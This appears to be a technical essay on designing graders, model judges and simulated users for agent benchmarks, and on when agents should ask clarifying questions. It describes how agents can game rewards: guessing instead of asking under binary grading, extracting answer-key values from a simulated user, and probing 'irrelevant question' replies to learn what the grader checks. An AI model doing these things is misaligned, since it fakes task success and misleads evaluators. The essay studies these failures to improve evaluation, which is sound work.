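Graders written by models often fail the test in the first line of the table. When Yin and colleagues had 19 models write graders from the instruction and environment alone, the graders rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid cases but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. In the records they analysed, most of the valid cases that were wrongly rejected came from graders that failed every case for their task. One such grader failed all nine valid solutions to a banking task because its list of allowed tools omitted a look-up that the task permitted. The model had tested the grader on its own solution, which also omitted the look-up,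 and even that test hadn't passed. Because the grader rejected everything, a builder who checked only the invalid cases would have thought it excellent.

The fourth step catches errors that a fixed set of cases can miss. In an *AgentProofBench* task about collecting certain files, a grading program judged all 12 ordinary cases correctly. The researchers then added another file that qualified and replayed the old answer, which did not include that file. The program still passed this answer because it looked for the relevant data in the wrong part of the new file.

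Some evidence suggests that results on such cases predict how useful a grader is. *AgentProofBench* also used grading programs to decide when an agent's work was ready to hand over, testing each program from two saved points in an attempt. Of the 33 programs that had made no errors on the planted cases for that start state, 32 led to a correct handover both times, compared with one of the 11 that had made at least one error.

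### What to leave to a model judge

Some requirements are hard to write as checks, such as whether a reply is polite or a summary covers the important points. If a model judges these, the builder has to choose how to combine its verdict with the results of the checks. In *StatePortal* (2026), which tests interactive software, a model compares the screen with a reference image because software can display the wrong thing even when its stored data is correct. As in Tool-Veritas, the model can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. The 80 faults planted for the test changed no stored field that the fixed checks read, so only the model could catch them.

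*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model differently, as a substitute when the checking program crashes, runs out of time or can't read a field. This keeps a technical fault from being counted as a failed attempt, but the model then judges facts that the program was meant to check. A builder who allows this should record which verdicts came from the model.

Narrow yes-or-no questions make a judge easier to verify. *ShellBench* (2026) has GPT-6.1 Sol answer such questions for 90 of its 100 tasks. Human annotators answered a sample of the same questions without seeing the model's verdicts. The model agreed with the annotators on 89.9% of the 278 questions where they reached a consensus. It passed 12 of the 76 cases that the annotators failed (16%) and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed (8%).

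Those rates apply to single questions, and the chance of an error grows when an attempt has to pass several. If a judge wrongly fails 8% of good answers, and its errors are independent, an attempt that deserves to pass five questions will fail at least one of them about a third of the time. This is a reason to use a program instead of the judge for every question a program can check.

Judges also vary from one run to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues got scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, but that range doesn't isolate the judge's variation. In each run, the agent attempted the 95 tasks again, a model wrote new grading criteria from the text of each task, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the attempts by those criteria.

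The standard deviation between runs was 5.4 points, which is still surprisingly large. The mean score was 69.4%, and if every verdict were an independent draw with that chance of a pass, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. Tasks that the agent reliably passes or fails would make it smaller. Either most verdicts were close to unpredictable or something shifted many of them together, though with 23 runs chance could account for part of the excess.

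To measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the judge, the judge has to grade the same attempts repeatedly. *Into the Unknown* (2026) does this for scientific research tasks, with two judges that each grade the same 52 submissions four times. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, had GPT-4o mini grade fixed samples of answers ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

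Replacing the judge can change verdicts more than rerunning it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single judge was 86% consistent with itself at a setting that makes its output fairly random, while different judges agreed on 76% of items. Averaging repeated verdicts from one judge reduces that judge's inconsistency but not the disagreement between judges. A builder should therefore fix the judge's exact version and write the criteria once, rather than have a model regenerate them for every run. A builder who changes the judge needs to regrade every agent's stored attempts.

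Planted failures can test judges too. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes a correct record of an agent's actions and damages it in one of nine ways, such as swapping a tool's name, cutting the record off halfway or padding it with repeated steps. The judge should prefer the undamaged record. One weakness it tests for is failing to notice that the agent passed a wrong value to a tool. A judge with that weakness could read the whole rebooking conversation and miss a wrong flight number, which a single line of code would catch every time.

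## Completing the instruction or letting the agent ask

Lists and constraint checks make the grader accept more end states. When the instruction leaves out something the user really wants, the builder can instead keep the recorded outcome and add the missing detail to the instruction, or have a simulated user reveal it when the agent asks.

### Writing the detail into the instruction

SWE-Bench Pro gives its lists of requirements and interfaces directly to the agent. For τ-Bench Verified, Cuadron and colleagues instead added the missing detail to the customers' scripts, so the agent still has to learn it in conversation. This amounts to a complete instruction if the customer names the card at the outset, but if the customer names it only when asked, the agent has to notice that something is missing.

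A longer instruction may still leave out what the tests require. SWE-Bench Pro adds extra fields to each issue, and Aggarwal and Hu's judges read these along with the issue. They still gave 115 of the 731 tasks (16%) the worst score, which is for tests that depend on how the developer wrote the fix. In SWE-bench Verified, which has no such fields, 39 of 500 tasks (8%) got that score. The two benchmarks draw on different projects, so this doesn't show that the fields are useless, but a builder who adds them should then audit the tests again.

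Completing the instruction also makes the task less like what users write. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied 112 SWE-bench issues that annotators had rated as badly underspecified. They sorted the missing information into six categories, including error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. They then had GPT-5 remove these kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified issues. Across 700 rewritten issues, a coding agent built on the open model Seed OSS 36B succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% on the originals. A developer who tested only with complete issues would expect almost twice the success rate that users would get with incomplete ones.

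An agent that trains only on complete instructions also gets no practice in noticing when details are missing. It might learn that anything the instruction doesn't mention is unimportant, since that was always true in training.

Keeping both the complete and the underspecified version of a task avoids some of this loss. The score on the complete version measures whether the agent can do the work, and the gap between the two scores measures how well it handles missing information.

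### Why one-shot matching rewards guessing

Nobody answers an agent's questions in a SWE-bench task. If the agent stops to ask what to call a new function, the code stays unchanged, so the tests fail and the attempt scores zero.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that under binary grading, a model's best response is never to abstain or ask for clarification, whatever it believes about the answer. A correct response scores 1 and any other response, including a request for clarification, scores 0, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1. The 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, classed nine of ten popular benchmarks as binary, including SWE-bench.

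The same applies to the baggage example if no customer can reply. With four equally likely totals, guessing gets an average reward of 0.25 and asking gets 0. In a training group where two of eight attempts match, an attempt that ends in a question gets the same advantage of −0.58 as one that books the wrong flight, so training makes the agent ask less often.

Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. A developer who compared only their accuracy would choose o4-mini, the model that guesses.

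They propose stating the scoring rule in the question and giving partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75, guessing gives a higher expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. An agent that can ask its user has a better option than abstaining, because it can continue once it has the answer, but it faces a similar trade-off between asking and guessing.

### When a question is worth its cost

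Let *b* be the agent's confidence in its best guess, *v* the value of getting the detail right and *c* the cost of asking. Guessing is worth *bv* on average. Asking is worth *v* − *c* if the user's answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − *b*)*v* > *c*.

The left side is what the agent expects to lose by guessing. Equivalently, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*v*. This is Kalai and colleagues' threshold, with asking in place of abstaining.

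For the customer with two credit cards, we can set *v* to 1 and *c* to 0.1 (both invented). If nothing favours either card, *b* is 0.5. Guessing then loses 0.5 on average and asking loses 0.1, so the agent should ask. If the customer's history makes the agent 95% sure of one card, guessing loses only 0.05 on average, so the agent should charge that card without asking.

If a customer doesn't care how many bags are on the booking, every valid total is right. Then *b* is 1, the agent loses nothing by guessing, and asking about bags wastes the customer's time.

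The agent often won't know whether the customer cares. Suppose it thinks the customer cares with probability *s*, and that its chance of guessing correctly in that case is *b*. It should then ask when *s*(1 − *b*)*v* > *c*. For a business traveller, *s* might be 0.1 and *b* 0.7, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.03*v* and a question isn't worth asking. For three people flying with skis, *s* might be 0.9 and *b* 0.2, so the expected loss is 0.72*v* and the agent should ask.

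The value of *c* used in training strongly affects when the agent learns to ask. If *c* is 0 and the user always answers correctly, asking never does worse than guessing, so the agent has no reason to stop asking. If *c* is 0.6, even asking about the two cards scores lower than guessing. Following Kalai and colleagues' suggestion, the builder could state *c* in the agent's instructions so that the agent can adjust when it changes.

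### Designing the simulated user

In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 simulates the user and has a copy of the original issue. It can restore details the reporter wrote, but it can't reveal a function name that appears only in the hidden tests. This makes it a fairly safe source of missing detail, although asking it won't help if the original issue was incomplete.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) give the user more exact knowledge in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and database questions from BIRD, and had annotators create three to five gaps in each by removing information, obscuring it or adding contradictions. A registry stores the answer for each gap.

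In HiL-Bench, the user says nothing until the agent calls a tool named `ask_human`. A language model then compares the question with the registry and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of the gaps. Otherwise it always replies "irrelevant question". *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) also requires specific questions. Its simulated operator answers only questions about a named object, so a general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no information.

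A user model that writes its own replies may reveal too much or get a fact wrong. *SWE-Clar* (2026), in which agents build software for a simulated client, adds a supervisor model that checks each reply for accuracy, completeness and scope. The coding agent receives only the approved version.

**When the agent can ask.** Some gaps become visible only after the agent has started work. Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks with only the task description and the question tool, and it asked questions about 11% of the gaps. With full access to the database and its documentation, it asked about 61% of them. A design that allows questions only at the start, like Vijayvargiya and colleagues', would miss much of the agent's ability to spot gaps.

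**Penalties and limits on questions.** The builder can penalise each question or each turn, or set a limit. *CONTRA* (2026) compares methods for coding agents under a limit of five questions. *ClarEval* (2026) recommends penalising excessive turns so that agents work out several needs before interrupting the user. But a penalty per turn can also encourage agents to put too much into one message. In an example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, one of GPT-5 Nano's questions covered the build workflow, the exact commands, the Makefile and any custom scripts.

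Trinh and colleagues use a score that penalizes pointless questions. It is the harmonic mean of *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and *precision*, the share of its questions that target a gap. This mean is low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

The test set also needs tasks with nothing to ask about, or an agent that always asks will seem able to tell when information is missing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) leaves half of its tasks fully specified for this reason. It makes the other half incomplete by removing details, such as the word "black" from a shopping request or the destination from a household chore. One resulting instruction is "put a mug somewhere", which the benchmark labels as underspecified. But a person who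 says "somewhere" may well mean that any place will do, in which case the agent has no need to ask.

*From Questions to Decisions* scores questions in a more principled way. A solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so a question about a fact that can't change it gets no credit, even if the question sounds sensible. Builders of booking tasks can't compute this as exactly, but they can record whether the customer would object to a different value for a missing detail.

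### When the user recites the answer key

Suppose a builder gives the simulated customer the whole recorded booking so that it can answer any question, but the script gives the customer no preference about luggage. When the agent asks about bags, the model playing the customer reads the record and replies, "No checked bags, please." The agent books 0 and passes because the reply, which looked like a preference, revealed part of the answer key.

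The rewards in the table show what this teaches the agent. They assume the invented frequencies from earlier, with 0 bags recorded in 70% of tasks, and a penalty of 0.1 per question. They also assume that the customer doesn't care about bags and that the agent gets everything else right.

| What the customer replies | What the grader accepts | Reward for always booking 0 | Reward for asking first |
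|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded total | Only the recorded total | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| "I don't mind" | Only the recorded total | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| "I don't mind" | Any valid total | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If the customer answers with the recorded choice, asking raises the agent's reward even though no customer benefits from the question. The agent will learn to ask about every field that the grader compares. If the customer answers honestly but the grader still accepts only the recorded total, asking doesn't help, and the agent does best by copying the annotators' usual choice. It may then stop asking the skiers too. The reward matches the customer's interests only if an indifferent customer says so and the grader accepts any valid total, using an outcome set or a constraint check.

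A simulated user who has no answer for a field may invent one. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents with different kinds of simulated users, found that 78% of the users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% conflicted with the task. Cases with a conflicting answer scored 0.14, and the rest scored 0.29. Agents tend to ask more on hard tasks, so the bad answers may not explain the whole difference. But an agent that follows an improvised request for three bags will fail if the grader checks for 0.

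To prevent both problems, the script should specify for every open field whether the user has a preference, has none or doesn't know. It also needs a standard reply, such as "I don't have a preference," for questions the builder didn't foresee. Any field that can get this reply needs a grader that accepts all its valid values. Reading a sample of conversations will show whether the user model follows the script.

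The checks in HiL-Bench wouldn't necessarily catch an incidental choice recited as an answer. Trinh and colleagues require each gap to have one unambiguous answer that the agent can't find or guess. No more than 5% of attempts may succeed without the question tool, and at least one model must succeed on close to 90% with all the answers provided. An arbitrary function name could meet all of these conditions. The actual gaps include the value a parser should return on failure and the form of a deprecation warning. A maintainer might have firm views on these or accept anything sensible. Several rounds of human review checked that the gaps were realistic and critical to the task, but a gap can be critical just because a test checks it.

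The "irrelevant question" reply also tells the agent that the registry has no answer for that detail. The agent can therefore ask questions to find out which details the grader checks, at a small penalty per question.

### Confirming before each change

Asking for confirmation is simpler than deciding what to ask. In an experiment by Cuadron and colleagues, a second model intercepts each tool call that would change the database, describes it in plain language and asks the simulated customer to approve it. The agent then makes the call or revises it. Such calls are only 14% to 18% of an agent's steps, so the customer is asked to confirm about once every six turns.

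They tested this on τ-Bench Verified with Qwen3-235B Thinking, both alone and with a reminder of the relevant rules just before each change. They also condensed long conversation histories in all four settings.

| Safeguard | Airline (%) | Retail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.0 | 66.9 |
| Customer confirmation | 68.7 | 80.5 |
| Reminder of the rules | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| Both | 78.7 | 77.7 |

Confirmation raised the score by 10.7 points on the airline tasks and 13.6 on the retail tasks, equivalent to about five and 16 more tasks, respectively. But the reminder, which doesn't involve the customer, helped about as much, and Cuadron and colleagues had already extended the customers' instructions in this version of the benchmark. Much of the gain may therefore come from catching mistakes about details the customer had already given, and the experiment can't show how much came from filling gaps.

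GPT-5 gained less, improving by 3.1 points on the airline tasks and 1.6 on the retail tasks with both safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 8.2 points on the airline tasks but lost 1.3 on the retail tasks.

Confirmation suits open details well. If the agent says, "I'll book no checked bags and charge the Visa card," the customer can object or say yes, depending on whether they care. The agent doesn't have to work out beforehand which fields matter. But it has to mention the detail in its summary, and the simulated customer must judge the detail against the script. A customer model that compares each proposal with the recorded outcome, and refuses until the two match, would again reveal that outcome to the agent.

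### How well agents ask

Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026 on 150 database tasks and 150 coding tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In the table, a needless question is one that targeted none of the registered gaps.

| Model and domain | Passed with all details (%) | Passed when it had to ask (%) | Gaps it asked about (%) | Needless questions (%) |
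|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 73.7 |

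The models missed many gaps and asked many questions that didn't help, so telling them to ask more often wouldn't be enough. The pass rates look especially bad because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four only 14% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that guessing would fail, which makes this a severe test. The rate of needless questions also depends on the registry, because a question counts as needless if it concerns a real ambiguity that the annotators overlooked or a detail the user might not mind.

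*PersonaCUABench* tests newer models on requests that simulated users leave incomplete more naturally. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occur, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. By a strict count, these 76% were needless, though some questions about stated requirements may have been reasonable confirmations.

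Asking about a missing detail also helped less than including it in the request would have. On the information tasks, agents asked about an omitted requirement in 33 cases and met it in 10. When the original request included the same requirements, agents met them 61% of the time. On tasks that required an action, they met 14 of 20 omitted requirements after asking. An agent can apparently ask the right question and still fail to get or use the answer, though these numbers are small.

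### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask, using 120 tasks in each domain and testing on another 30. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also gained the share of gaps it had found. Recall, precision and the pass rate all improved on the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller.

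That transfer suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps. But the reward gives little weight to the user's time. Counting only the per-question amounts, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. An agent could ask more than five needless questions there for each useful one and still gain reward overall.

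The reward also depends on finding registered gaps, not on completing the task. If some registered answers are incidental choices, the model earns reward directly for extracting them. A safer reward would depend mainly on whether the user got an acceptable result, minus a penalty for each question.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, to write questions for a separate coding agent. They first trained it on examples, then used GRPO to reward questions that were new, specific, answerable by the user and likely to matter. They didn't use the coding agent's success as the reward because running it for every set of questions would have taken too much compute. The trained model, CLARITI, asks all its questions before the coding agent starts.

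The test used 250 SWE-bench Verified issues with information removed:

| Who asked the questions | Issues solved (%) | Average questions | Questions the full issue could answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 36.9 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
| Nobody, with the full issue | 41.6 | 0 | – |

CLARITI recovered about three-quarters of the loss from the missing information. It led GPT-5 by only three issues but asked 41% fewer questions. About 63% of each model's questions asked for something that the full issue didn't contain or that the agent already had. The models' questions differed mainly in subject, with 26.4% of CLARITI's about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' earlier analysis, error information had the strongest association with success, though the ranking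 was uncertain.

They also trained a version without the reward for answerable questions. It solved only 24.4% of the issues, and they conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. The results support this only weakly, because the share of answerable questions fell only to 34.1%, still slightly above GPT-5 Nano's. The agent solved 29.6% of the issues with GPT-5 Nano's questions, so something else about the questions must have changed too.

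Asking is also less valuable when answers are unreliable. If a question has a 37% chance of getting a useful answer, and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, it should ask when 0.37(1 − *b*)*v* > *c*. With *v* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the agent should stop asking when its confidence *b* reaches 73%, instead of 90%.

*CONTRA* describes a similar trade-off among methods for coding agents. A model left to decide for itself whether to ask often misses necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, an older method, writes several programs for the same request and asks about differences in how they behave. But many of its questions are unnecessary, because programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about, just as two acceptable bookings can.

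### Alternatives to asking

An agent can sometimes find the missing detail in the user's history. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests this with phone tasks in which some details can be inferred from past behaviour and others are known only to the user. By default, the best agent asked about only 44.3% of the details it couldn't have inferred. Depending on the agent, 23% to 40% of the questions asked were unnecessary.

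A grader should require a detail from the history only if any careful reader would infer the same detail from it. If a customer has used one card for 19 of 20 bookings, the agent has a good reason to use it again, but 11 of 20 isn't enough. As in the audit, a second person can check this by trying to infer the detail without seeing the recorded outcome.

If the policy sets a default, the agent doesn't have to ask the customer or infer a preference. For example, the airline's policy could include the rule "If the customer doesn't mention bags, book none." This one rule covers every task, the agent can read it before acting, and the builder doesn't have to invent a preference for each customer. The rule should be one a real airline might adopt, and the builder has to correct any recorded outcome that breaks it. The builder should also keep some tasks in which the customer does have a preference,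 or agents may learn to apply the default regardless of what the customer says.

Some choices are also easy to undo. If correcting a wrong guess loses *r*, which is less than *v*, the agent should ask only when (1 − *b*)*r* > *c*. With two equally likely options and *r* and *c* both 0.1, guessing loses 0.05 on average, while asking loses 0.1. The agent should choose one, tell the user and change it if the user objects. A grader therefore has to wait for the user's reply before checking the end state.

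τ-bench's airline policy lets customers add bags to a booking but not remove them. An agent that doesn't know how many bags the customer wants therefore has a reason to book 0, which can be corrected later. The annotator's choice of 0 in the three-passenger booking may have been arbitrary, but it would be the right answer if the policy required agents to prefer reversible choices.
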